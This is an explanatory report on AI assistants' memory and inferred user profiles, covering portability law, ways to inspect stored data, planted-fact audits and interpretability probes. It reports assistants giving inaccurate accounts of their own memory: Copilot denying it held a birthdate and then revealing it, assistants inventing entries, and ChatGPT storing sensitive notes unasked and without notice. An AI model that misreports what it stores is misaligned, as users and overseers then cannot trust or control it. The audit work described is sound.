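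Utah has the most ambitious American portability law outside health care. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires social media companies to share a user's data with other services through an open protocol. It does not cover assistants, because it defines a social media service as one where account holders post content for others to see. It also exempts inferences. Amendments that take effect in July 2027 give companies five business days to provide a copy of the data, but do not extend the act to AI. They also state that no company has to accept incoming data. The bill that created the act included a general right for consumers to correct inaccurate data, according to an earlier text from the Utah Legislature.

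State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that New Jersey's A5607 would restrict the use of chat logs for profiling and generally limit their storage to two years. The bill was in committee in November. Its provisions would protect users by limiting how much a provider's model of them contains, but would not help them take that model elsewhere.

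### The gluten example, right by right

The table applies the main rights to three items: the user's own statement, a history of searches for gluten-free bakeries, and the false note.

| Right | Stated: "gluten makes me ill" | Observed: bakery searches | Inferred: "User now eats gluten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, correction | Yes, if wrong or outdated | Only if the log is wrong | Yes |
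| GDPR, portability | Yes | Yes | No |
| DMA, portability (if the assistant were designated) | Yes | Yes, continuously | No, under the draft guidelines |
| CCPA, access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if part of a profile and not a trade secret |
| CCPA, correction | Yes | Only if the log is wrong | Yes |
| CCPA, machine-readable copy | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |

Nobody would want to move that note, but the same exclusion applies to accurate inferences, which are often the hardest part of a user model to replace. The user can tell a new assistant about gluten in one sentence. But over three years, the old assistant may have worked out how much detail the user wants in a recipe and which suggestions they ignore. The user may never have put any of this into words, so they could not tell the new assistant about it.

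Users can work around the gap in two ways. They can request the inferences under the right of access and paste the answer into the new assistant. Language models can read ordinary prose, so the lack of a machine-readable format matters less than it would for a hospital's software. Users can also export their old chats and let the new assistant draw its own conclusions. Both take effort, and an access request can take a month. The new assistant might infer something different from the same chats, or repeat the mistake about the cake. Neither method helps with preference vectors or tuned weights.

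### Whether inferences should be portable

The case for extending the right is that users supplied the conversations from which the provider drew its conclusions, and they have to spend that time again if they can't take the conclusions with them when they leave. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) calls the freedom to leave a safety feature, because learning that another chatbot is safer is of little use to someone who would lose too much by switching.

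The benefit to users of moving a profile is less certain. Buhayh and colleagues used data on films, books and video games to simulate people switching between a general recommendation system and a specialized one. Portability's effect on how well the recommendations suited people depended on the algorithm. Choosing films is a much narrower task than the work people give an assistant, so the result is only a reason to doubt that every transfer will help.

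Providers can object that inferences reveal trade secrets. The objection has some merit for scores and vectors, whose structure may expose how a system works, and for bulk transfers, which a rival could study for patterns. It is weak for a single sentence about someone's diet. The user can already demand that sentence under Article 15, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, regulators and courts can examine a claim of secrecy without making the material public.

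A related worry is that companies may spend less on developing better inferences if competitors can collect the results for free. No study has measured this effect for assistants. The import tools at Google and Anthropic suggest that at least some providers expect to gain from customers who switch, though a company with many more users to lose might not.

Other people's data are a more serious difficulty. A profile may record a friend's love of sponge cake, a partner's illness or a colleague's salary, and those people have not agreed to any transfer. Under the draft DMA guidelines, a transfer includes such data, but gatekeepers should offer tools for leaving them out. Utah's amendments will instead require the other person's consent before their data are transferred as part of someone's social connections. This can work on a social network, where the friend has an account and can answer a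 request. An assistant has no way to ask the friend, so a rule for assistants would have to rely on the user, or on software, to remove such details.

A complete profile in one file can also endanger the user if someone else gets hold of it. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a person in a conflict zone who is stopped at a checkpoint with a readable record on their phone of everything they told an AI. Inferences could make that file more dangerous, since it might name a religion or political view that the person never stated. This risk supports letting people choose which entries to export, but it is a poor reason to leave out inferences altogether, because the provider holds them either way and the right of access already lets the user download them.

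## Reading the stored profile and testing whether it is complete

A user can check whether an assistant has stored "User now eats gluten" in four ways, listed from least to most effort: reading the memory page in the settings, asking the assistant, downloading the account archive, and making a formal access request under a law such as the GDPR. All four can leave things out, so failing to find the note is only weak evidence that the assistant does not have it.

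### The memory page

Claude's memory page comes closest to showing the stored text. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the memory as a list of short files that the user can open, edit or delete. If the user has opted in to sensitive topics (Anthropic's example is a gluten allergy), a notice appears each time Claude saves one. The memory page does not cover the old chats that Claude can search if the user has a paid plan.

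ChatGPT's memory summary is less complete. OpenAI calls it "a high-level view" and says a detail may be missing because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that the page does not display individually. OpenAI's help page does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, and some would prefer to keep it. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes having used the list as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning a set of exact instructions. A user can check such a list line by line, but a text that the system keeps rewriting is much harder to check that way.

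Gemini's page shows what users typed into it or asked Gemini to save. For past chats, it has only an on/off switch, according to 9to5Google (2026), and connected apps have a separate settings page. If Gemini inferred from someone's YouTube history that they bake with wheat flour, neither page would show that inference.

### Asking the assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users they can ask the assistant what it remembers. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write out its memories "verbatim, exactly as they appear in your memory". It also gives people switching from another assistant a longer prompt, which ends by asking the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete.

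When a user asks an assistant what it has stored about them, the model generates the reply as it would any other answer. It works from whatever the application has placed in the context window, so it cannot report an old chat that no search has retrieved. It may merge or skip entries in the window. It may also invent one, such as "User enjoys Italian food" after three notes about risotto, because that is a plausible continuation. If the user asks whether the list is complete, the model generates that answer too, and there is no guarantee that any software has counted the entries in the database.

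An assistant's denial that it holds a piece of information is also unreliable. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) records a case in which Microsoft's Copilot denied having a user's date of birth, then gave it when the request was worded differently.

Users can also ask about a single answer. Google writes that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain the information it used from connected sources, and that users can ask if it doesn't. However, a model has no built-in record of why it wrote a sentence, so unless the application supplies one, the model reconstructs the explanation from the conversation so far.

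### The archive and the formal request

Older ChatGPT archives contained saved memories, but not as a list. Dash and colleagues found them by searching the conversation logs for messages in which the "bio" tool confirmed an update. These logs show when and where a note originated, but they record what the system wrote, which can differ from what it holds now. A note that the user has since deleted may still appear in the log of the chat. If the user deleted the chat instead, the note would be missing from the archive, but ChatGPT may still be using it because it stores saved memories separately from chats.

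Anthropic says Claude's archive should include everything in its memory. Users of any assistant with a memory page can check their archive by searching the downloaded file for an entry shown on that page.

A formal request can ask for more than the download contains. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used their right of access under the GDPR and received files containing their conversations, shared chats and ratings of replies. A user who writes to OpenAI should therefore name the missing items: the material behind the memory summary, conclusions drawn from connected apps, any vectors fitted to the user, and logs of deleted memories. OpenAI may keep those logs for up to 30 days, so it could delete them before it has to answer.

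### Planting known facts

An outsider can measure what these views omit by giving the assistant facts chosen in advance. The tester opens a new account and writes down about 20 facts about an invented person. The facts should be unusual, because a model could guess common ones, such as that somebody likes pizza. The tester mentions them in passing over several ordinary chats, without using the word "remember". After waiting a few days for the memory to update, the tester notes which facts appear in each view.

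The second half of the test measures which facts change the answers. For each fact, the tester writes a question that does not mention it but whose answer should depend on it, then asks it with memory on and with memory off. "What should I cook tonight?" is a poor question for someone who avoids gluten, because the assistant might suggest a gluten-free dish such as risotto even with memory off. A request for a birthday cake recipe is better, because most cakes contain wheat flour.

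Answers vary between attempts, so the tester has to repeat each question. Suppose nine cakes out of ten are gluten-free with memory on, and one out of ten with memory off. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. A tester checking 20 facts needs a strict threshold. If the tester accepted any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, about one fact would appear to matter even if none did.

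The two conditions should differ only in memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats work well for this because the tester chooses at the start whether the chat uses existing memories, and the chat adds no new ones. The unpersonalized option also turns off custom instructions and plugins, so the test account should have neither. In Gemini, the tester has to turn off personalization before the first message. In Claude, the tester should pause memory and turn off the search of past chats.

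Suppose the memory page lists 14 of the 20 facts, and 17 of them change the answers. Even if all 14 listed facts are among those 17, the assistant is using at least 17 − 14 = 3 facts that the page does not show. The number cannot exceed 6, because only 6 facts are missing from the page. More generally, if the tester plants N facts, of which L are listed and U affect answers, the number used but not shown is

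at least max(0, U − L) and at most min(U, N − L).

Comparing the two lists fact by fact gives the exact number. If it is 5, 12 of the 14 listed facts affected the answers and the other two had no measurable effect.

The three facts that changed nothing may still be stored. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own score for factual recall as 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier. By that measure, ChatGPT fails to recall about one in six of the facts it should. The test therefore gives a lower limit on what the assistant has stored, but can't show that a fact is absent.

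The test also doesn't show where the facts missing from the page come from. They could be in a hidden store, or the assistant could be finding them in old chats. The test also assumes that the off switch stops all use of memory. If some memory stays in use, the answers given with memory on and off will both reflect the fact, and the tester will undercount the missing facts. OpenAI reserves limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. The test covers only the facts that the tester planted, so it will miss conclusions that nobody anticipated, including those the model draws without writing them down.

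### Five assistants under test

Jarin and colleagues ran the first half of such a test in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, from diet to blood type, and worked these details into ordinary requests to the free versions of five assistants, including the companion app Replika. They then deleted the chats, so that only stored memory should have remained. To see what was stored, they read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail separately. The table shows how many of the 83 details each method revealed.

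| Assistant | Memory page | General question | One question per detail | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |

The general question, the one most users would think of, was a poor guide to what the assistants held. Claude gave 5 details when asked it, but its memory page listed 21. For ChatGPT, questions about single details revealed the most, but they still missed 8 of the 67 details found across the three views. Such questions are also of little use to ordinary users, who would have to already know what to ask about.

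The 26 further details that ChatGPT gave when asked about them one by one do not prove that it keeps a second, hidden memory, because some may have come from the deleted chats. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to take effect. When the researchers deleted the memories as well and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its replies to such questions. Under either explanation, the assistant has information that its memory page does not show the user.

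These numbers will soon be out of date. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's memory through its saved-memories controls, so they seem to have tested the older list, not the summary. They used only two invented people, and paid versions may behave differently. The study measured what the assistants could recall when asked. It did not compare ordinary answers with memory on and off, so it did not measure how memory influences those answers.

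### What real memory stores contain

Planted facts can show what a view leaves out, but not what builds up over years of real use. The most careful source on that is still the set of donated accounts that Dash and colleagues analysed. Each participant had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. Users had asked for 84 of the notes (4%), and these came from just 25 people.

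The researchers' figures suggest that ChatGPT stored sensitive information on its own initiative, although OpenAI's documentation stated that it would not. The 7% of notes in specially protected categories come to about 140. Even if all 84 notes that users requested were among them, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive notes unasked. The labels are approximate, so the true number could be lower, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Of the participants, 54% had at least one sensitive note, and 35% had a note about their health.

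Of the notes about the user's state of mind, 73% recorded a desire, such as a goal or preference, and 14% recorded an emotion. ChatGPT thus mostly kept the more lasting kind of information, as its makers intended. Errors in notes about desires are also more serious, because the system treats these notes as valid for a long time.

The link between a note and the user's own words was often hard to see from one message. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model that judged the notes rated them 4.25 on average when it had the user's full history and 3.4 when it had only the message that triggered the note. A memory page that linked each note to a single message would therefore make many notes look unfounded.

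Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* is a larger but rougher analysis. Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 people, apparently the same donors as in Zaman and Hoque's study. About 65% of the notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Two contained working credentials, one of them a database password from a student's homework. About 5.8% identified other people, such as a user's children or colleagues, and more than a quarter of users had at least one such note.

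Garimella found that users had explicitly requested only 0.6% of the notes, compared with 4.6% in Zaman and Hoque's count. He relied on GPT-5's judgement, while they looked for words such as "remember" and grouped notes by conversation.

He also looked at each person's notes together. Among the 577 people with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of being identified by a stranger and 2.3% at high risk. A home city, an employer and a spouse's first name are each unremarkable, but together they may identify one person. A user who reads the memory page one line at a time could easily miss this risk.

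### What users believe is stored

Many people do not know that a stored profile exists. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group thought that an assistant's memory lasts only as long as one chat, and some of them opened a new chat to clear an earlier misunderstanding. Others confused memory with the data used to train the model, and many admitted that they did not understand it at all. People who believe that memory ends with the chat have no reason to check a stored profile for errors.

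People who use AI companions seem more aware of being remembered, but they disagree about who controls what the companion remembers. One participant in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) was sure that the provider keeps "a copy on their side of things", while others felt in control of how the companion saw them.

The assistants do little to correct such beliefs. Columbia Journalism Review counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT, it sometimes saved a note without showing the notice that it had updated its memory.

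In interviews, some users have asked to see more of what an assistant stores about them and how it uses that information. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled users, called the ability to view and delete memories "a safety net, a safeguard". Another wanted the assistant to indicate when a stored fact was shaping an answer, and why. Users of companion apps in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) also wanted to inspect and change what the app had stored, and one wanted it to ask permission before using a memory. Both studies are small, so they don't show how many users want these features.

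### Scrutable user models

Researchers worked on these demands long before chatbots had memories. In the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that user models should be *scrutable*, meaning that a person willing to make the effort can find out what information a program holds about them, where it came from and how it affects what the program does. An early application was a program that coached people learning a text editor and tracked which commands each person seemed to know.

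Kay's "um" toolkit stored evidence and drew conclusions from it only when a program needed them. Each piece of evidence had a source and a type, such as whether the user had stated it or the program had observed it. A separate rule then weighed the evidence.

In the gluten case, such a system would store two pieces of evidence about the user's diet, the statement "gluten makes me ill" and the later request for a sponge-cake bakery, instead of the conclusion "User now eats gluten". Using a rule that ranks direct statements above observed behaviour, it would infer that the user still avoids gluten. Someone who disagreed could see which rule and evidence led to that inference.

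The makers of today's assistants could store evidence this way, since each note already comes from a conversation. Showing how a note affects an answer is harder. Kay's programs applied explicit rules that a person could read, whereas a language model turns its notes into a reply through billions of arithmetic operations.

### What an audit log would have to record

An audit log is a record that lets someone later reconstruct what a system did. To investigate why an assistant suggested pasta to a user who avoids gluten, an auditor would need at least the following:

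| What to record | Possible entry for the pasta reply |
|---|---|
| Time, model version and memory settings | June 3, 18:02; version number; memory on |
| Exact wording of every personal item in the context window | "User avoids gluten"; "User now eats gluten" |
| Origin of each item | Chat of March 2, stated; chat of May 20, inferred |
| Reason the item was there | Loaded into every chat, or found by a search |
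| Use outside the reply | Web search for "easy pasta recipes" |
| Changes to each item, with date and author | None since the system saved it |

The log has to keep the exact wording because a memory summary changes, and the sentence that caused a problem may be gone by the time someone complains. The log should also include web searches, because ChatGPT may add remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to its search terms. A wrong detail can then distort the results before the model begins to write its reply.

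Consumer assistants offer parts of such a record. In May 2026 OpenAI began listing memory sources beneath ChatGPT's replies (Devicebase, *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT*, 2026), though it warns that the list may not include every factor behind a reply. Claude shows its searches of old chats and links to the ones it cites. Gemini labels replies that draw on saved information or earlier chats. Google warns in *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* that the label for earlier chats sometimes appears by mistake, and it gives the same warning about the label for saved information.

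Companies that pay for Claude get an audit log. It records when an organization's owner switches memory on or off, but not the changes members make to their own memories, so an auditor could not use it to find out when a note about gluten changed or who changed it.

*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a more complete design in a narrower field. Its system, EZCollegeApp, helps students fill in application forms. The system's memory accepts an entry only with a link to supporting evidence, keeps conflicting entries side by side, and lets an auditor undo a bad entry. Such a memory would show the two notes about gluten as a conflict for someone to resolve.

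Even a perfect log shows only that a note was in the model's context window, not that it changed the answer. The assistant might have suggested pasta without it. To find out, the provider has to rerun the request several times without the note and compare the replies. This requires the original model version and the full text of the context window, and each run takes about as much computation as the original reply. A provider could reasonably do this for complaints and for a random sample of conversations, but not for every reply.

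The log would also be another copy of the user's personal information. If it keeps the wording of every note, it will still contain notes the user has deleted from memory, but if it keeps only reference numbers, the auditor can no longer see the text the model was given. A workable compromise is to restrict access to the log and keep it for a short period, as long as the user has enough time to notice the problem and complain.

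## Reading what the model infers without writing it down

A user asks for a week of dinner ideas and mentions that the landlord has raised the rent again. The assistant suggests meals made mostly of lentils and rice. These suit someone on a tight budget, though the user never stated an income and the memory page has no entry about money.

Much smaller hints can have the same effect. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a machine-learning study of Reddit comments, concludes that ordinary writing contains signs of identity that people may not mean to reveal. *DAIQ* (2025) finds that language models guess demographic attributes from a single question.

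A model's guess about its user can also affect some answers but not others. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured models' internal estimates of a user's expertise and the reading level of the models' replies. Changing the user's race or gender shifted the estimate but hardly affected the reading level, while changing socioeconomic status shifted both. Someone who compared only the replies would have missed the race and gender biases, even though the internal estimates influenced answers in other tasks.

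### Finding a guess with a linear probe

As a language model processes a chat, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something about the user from one such list.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether these numbers reflect a guess about income. The researcher collects 2,000 chats from people whose income is known to be low or high, runs each through the model and records the list h at one layer, at the end of the user's last message. Using 1,600 of the chats, the researcher fits a probe, which gives each of the 4,096 numbers a weight so that the weighted sum is larger for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes. If the probe classifies 85% of the remaining 400 chats correctly,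 where guessing would get about 50%, the model's activity contains information that correlates with income.

That still doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activity also reflects the words of the chat, so the probe may simply have learned that people with low incomes mention rent more often. To find out, the researcher adds a multiple of the probe's weights w to the activity while the model is answering and checks whether the dinners change. In one line, the probe and the push are

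P(low income | h) = σ(w · h + b), h′ = h + αw,

where b is a constant, σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α sets the direction and strength of the push. If a push away from "low income" puts salmon on the menu while the text of the chat stays the same, the direction w affects the answer. Researchers call this *steering*.

The researcher also has to try random pushes of the same size, because disturbing a model's activity in any direction can change its answers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), random pushes changed 27% of one model's answers about its user. It is also useful to run the same tests on an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even some causal tests, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random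 weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion.

### TalkTuner

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used such probes in TalkTuner, a prototype that ran on a version of Meta's Llama 2. A dashboard beside the chat showed users the model's current guesses about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change a guess, and the software then steered the model towards the new value.

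The probes were right for 94% to 98% of the test chats, but language models had written those chats by playing users with given attributes. In a study with 19 people, the guesses about age, gender and education were right a little under 80% of the time after six exchanges. Participants generally liked seeing the guesses and being able to change them, though some were uncomfortable that the model had made them at all. The study was too small to show how the public would react.

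Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since shown that the high scores are weak evidence of an internal user model. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of text from the same chats, with no access to the model's activity, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. The role-played users' wording revealed their attributes, so the probes had almost no room to do better. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. TalkTuner's steering is better evidence, because it changed the model's answers while the chat stayed the same.

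Probes trained on obvious clues can also fail on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained one kind of probe on prompts that began with a direct statement about the user. It scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural chats. A dashboard built on such probes could therefore do very well in laboratory tests and still mislead most of its users.

### What the model assumes and what is true

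If a well-paid user complains about the rent, the model may wrongly assume that they have a low income. Training a probe on users' real incomes would penalize it for detecting that assumption, even though the assumption explains why the model suggests lentils.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research group Transluce tried to predict what the model assumes about its user. To test what it assumes about nationality, they add a question such as where to renew a driving licence. If the reply names an office in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user is in Japan. They call this assumption the model's *revealed belief*.

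They then trained a *decoder*, a copy of the language model that takes another copy's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary words. The technique comes from *LatentQA* (2024). Someone using a decoder can ask "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" instead of training a separate classifier for every attribute, as probing requires. Choi and colleagues trained the decoder on synthetic examples, up to about 109,000 for one model, and kept only those where the model's answers were consistent with the intended attribute.

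On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right gender in 56% of cases. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, asking directly gave the right gender in 26% of cases when the model could answer freely and 6% with multiple choice. The decoder was right in 47% of cases, which is no better than guessing at random between the two most common answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

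Their steering tests show that a decoder can read the model's guess about the user accurately without providing a reliable way to correct it. One decoder read a single middle layer and another read all the layers, with about equal accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the model's activity until the single-layer decoder indicated a different user, the model's answers changed much less than the decoder's output. With the all-layer decoder, the answers usually changed too. A dashboard built on the single-layer decoder could have shown the user a successful correction while the assistant kept answering much as before.

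Other researchers look for the parts of the network that represent a guess about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a guess about gender, prompted by a message about lifting weights, to individual neurons, the small units in each layer. Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons associated with France. Strengthening them made the model more likely to treat the user as French, and the decoder's report shifted in the same direction, although nobody had trained the decoder on such changes.

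Holmov and colleagues trained their system to both read and steer a model's inferences about its user. It compresses the 4,096 numbers from a chat into 128, then adds those 128 to the activity of a second copy of the model, which isn't given the chat. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy answers multiple-choice questions about the user as the first does. Steering with the 128 numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about its user to the chosen value, compared with 21% for steering the full activity and 13% for random steering.

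But the same pushes also changed 37% of the answers about attributes the researchers had not meant to change. A user who changed the income setting might find that the assistant also assumed a different level of education. The 78% is also somewhat inflated, since it comes from the push strength that worked best. It measures answers to questions about the user, and for ordinary requests, such as a film recommendation, Holmov and colleagues give only examples.

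### Turning activity into text

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. If the model has inferred that the user is recently bereaved, a dashboard with settings for age and income won't show it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended method, in which one copy of a model turns internal activity into a written description and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. If the description leaves out that the user seems short of money, the second copy has less information for rebuilding the activity.

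Training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately, so nothing in it directly requires the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, but found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The descriptions included traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context revealed them.

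The descriptions can also be wrong. One description listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a conversation that did not contain it. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the conversation, but a false statement about what the model concluded from it is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and seek confirmation by other methods before they rely on a finding. A description such as "The user seems anxious about money" would deserve some trust if it appeared after several messages and steering changed the model's answers accordingly.

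Another limit is the amount of text the method has to generate, which is hundreds of tokens (words or word pieces) for every point it examines in the text. At 300 tokens per point, describing every point in a 2,000-token chat would take 600,000 tokens. Describing only the end of each of ten user messages would take 3,000, few enough for a provider to generate when a user asks or complains.

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from a full account of how models work towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activity into text was proving workable, and Anthropic was using such tools as the basis for monitors on its models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors look for misbehaviour by the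 model, and a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time. A regulator who used the same tools to decide whether an assistant had treated a customer as poor would need stronger evidence than one description from them.

### Taste stored as numbers

The guesses described so far are temporary, whereas preference vectors and weights tuned to one user stay in storage between chats.

A preference vector can personalize a *reward model*, a program that scores possible replies by how much a person would like them. The system describes each reply y by a list of features f(y) and gives each user a preference vector v. The probability that the user prefers reply A to reply B is then

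P(A preferred to B) = σ(v · (f(A) − f(B))).

Suppose there are only two features, brevity and formality, and the user's vector is (2, −1), so the user likes short, informal replies. Reply A scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for formality, and reply B scores 0.3 and 0.8. The weighted difference is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 1.8, which gives a probability of about 86% that the user prefers A. Each time the user chooses between two replies, the system adjusts the user's vector to make that choice more likely.

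A user could read this vector because its two features have names. In practice, the system usually learns the features from many people's choices, and they have no names or fixed meanings. A developer could mix the features together, adjust every user's vector to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. The third number in a vector might then reflect a mix of preferences for brevity, formality and rice, so explaining that number alone to the user would be pointless.

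A set of extra weights tuned to one user is called an *adapter*. A common design leaves the model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain only 65,536 if the short side of each is eight numbers long. An adapter that changes 64 such matrices has about 4.2 million numbers. The gluten mistake from the sponge-cake chat could be spread across many of them, so deleting any one number might not remove it.

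An auditor can still compare answers with the adapter on and off, as with memory, but the comparison can't produce a list of everything the adapter has learned.

### Replacing the numbers with a written profile

The obvious remedy is to store a user's tastes as text, as saved memories do. An entry might read "Prefers short recipes with weights in grams; avoids gluten." But a few sentences may not hold as much information as millions of numbers.

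Experiments differ on how much accuracy a model would lose without the adapter. In 2024 Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani compared adapters with text on seven personalization tasks, such as writing a headline in a particular author's style. Giving the model relevant passages from the user's own earlier documents improved results by an average of 14.92% over no personalization. Adapters improved them by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%, so giving up the adapter reduces the improvement by about one percentage point. Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues, who also gave each user an adapter that year, found that adapters clearly beat methods relying on text alone. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Salemi and Zamani found that adapters helped more when a user had a longer history.

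Both experiments used people's original documents, either alongside a short profile or instead of one, and a short profile has to leave out most of that material. TEARS, a 2024 recommendation system that writes an editable summary of each user's taste, came closer to testing the idea. It outperformed three standard systems that store only vectors, but did so by combining the summary with a vector learned from the user's ratings, so part of the user model stayed unreadable. For an assistant, a small loss of accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for a profile the user can check, at least where mistakes matter, as they do with diet or money.

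A model can also draw conclusions from a written profile. It may guess a user's income from "Prefers cheap meals", and that guess may then affect its advice about holidays or schools. The profile lets the user read what is stored, but it doesn't show these inferences.

### Whether users should see the guesses

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites earlier work arguing that it is ethically necessary to show people the model's picture of them, because that picture may include protected attributes they would want to know about or change. DAIQ also warns of hidden profiles that users can neither inspect nor opt out of. Unless the assistant's inferences are displayed, the user with the raised rent cannot know that it has assumed a low income, and may think it recommends lentils to everyone.

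The display may often be wrong, either because the model has misjudged the user or because the decoder has misread the model. Showing a misjudgment is useful because the user can then object to it. A misreading is more troubling. In the test by Choi and colleagues, 27% of the decoder's readings did not match the model's revealed belief about gender. If that rate held for a dashboard of ten attributes, two or three of them would be wrong at any time, and a user who "corrected" a guess the model had never made could make the answers worse. A provider could reduce this risk by showing the user one answer with the supposed assumption and one without it, so that the user can see whether there is anything to correct.

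What people read may also hurt them, as the reaction to Bing's "Has narcissistic tendencies" showed. Choi and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an assistant infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's fears. Showing that person the word "paranoid" could do harm, but so could letting the assistant keep acting on the guess. For mental health, it would be better to stop the assistant from adapting to the guess, as Choi and colleagues propose for attributes that users did not intend to disclose. Guesses about income or expertise are less sensitive, and a provider could show them when a user asks.

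Displays could also make manipulation easier. A teenager might set their age to 35, so a provider could not use that setting to control access to adult material. A company could show a flattering profile to win trust while its system adapted to a different one. But secrecy makes this kind of deception even easier, since nobody outside the company can compare the profile with the answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it, but users can't apply that test to an assumption they have never seen.

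Displaying the model's guesses also creates a privacy risk. A guess that would have disappeared after the reply becomes text, and DAIQ points out that other systems may then log it, combine it with other data or act on it. Generating the display only on request and deleting it afterwards would avoid most of this risk, though an auditor investigating a complaint would then have to generate it again.

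Trade secrecy is a weak objection to showing a plain result such as "probably on a low income", just as it is to exporting a sentence about someone's diet. But an outside auditor would need access to the model's internal activity to check that result, or would have to rely on readings that the provider chose and produced.

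## Correcting a wrong belief and checking that it stays corrected

A user who avoids gluten opens the memory page, finds "User now eats gluten" and deletes it. That evening the assistant suggests risotto, which is usually gluten-free. A month later it recommends a bakery whose cakes all contain wheat. The deletion removed only one copy of the belief, and the assistant either used another copy or inferred it again from an old chat about sponge cake.

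### Where the copies are

One misread request can leave traces in many places:

| Copy | What it might contain | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | "User now eats gluten" | Deleting the note |
| Memory summary | Half a sentence about the user's cooking | Correcting the summary, at least until the next rewrite |
| Source chat | The request for a bakery | Deleting the chat |
| Search index | A vector for that request | The provider, after the user deletes the chat |
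| Later notes and chats | "User bakes with wheat flour", written after the assistant offered such a recipe | Finding and deleting each one |
| Caches | Recently used text that the provider keeps ready to save time | Usually time |
| Connected tools | Wheat flour on a shopping list in another app | Correcting it in that app |
| Logs and backups | The deleted note | The provider's retention schedule |

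Users can reach only some of these copies, and the controls differ. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact but leaves its source in place. With Claude's older summary, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the summary within 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the newer, topic-by-topic memory to August 25. Anthropic states that entries in this newer memory remain when the user deletes the chat they came from. Someone who deletes only the sponge-cake chat therefore leaves the error in memory and loses the evidence of where it came from.

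Corrections can also take time. Google warns that when a user changes or deletes something in a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, Gemini's answers may not reflect the change for days.

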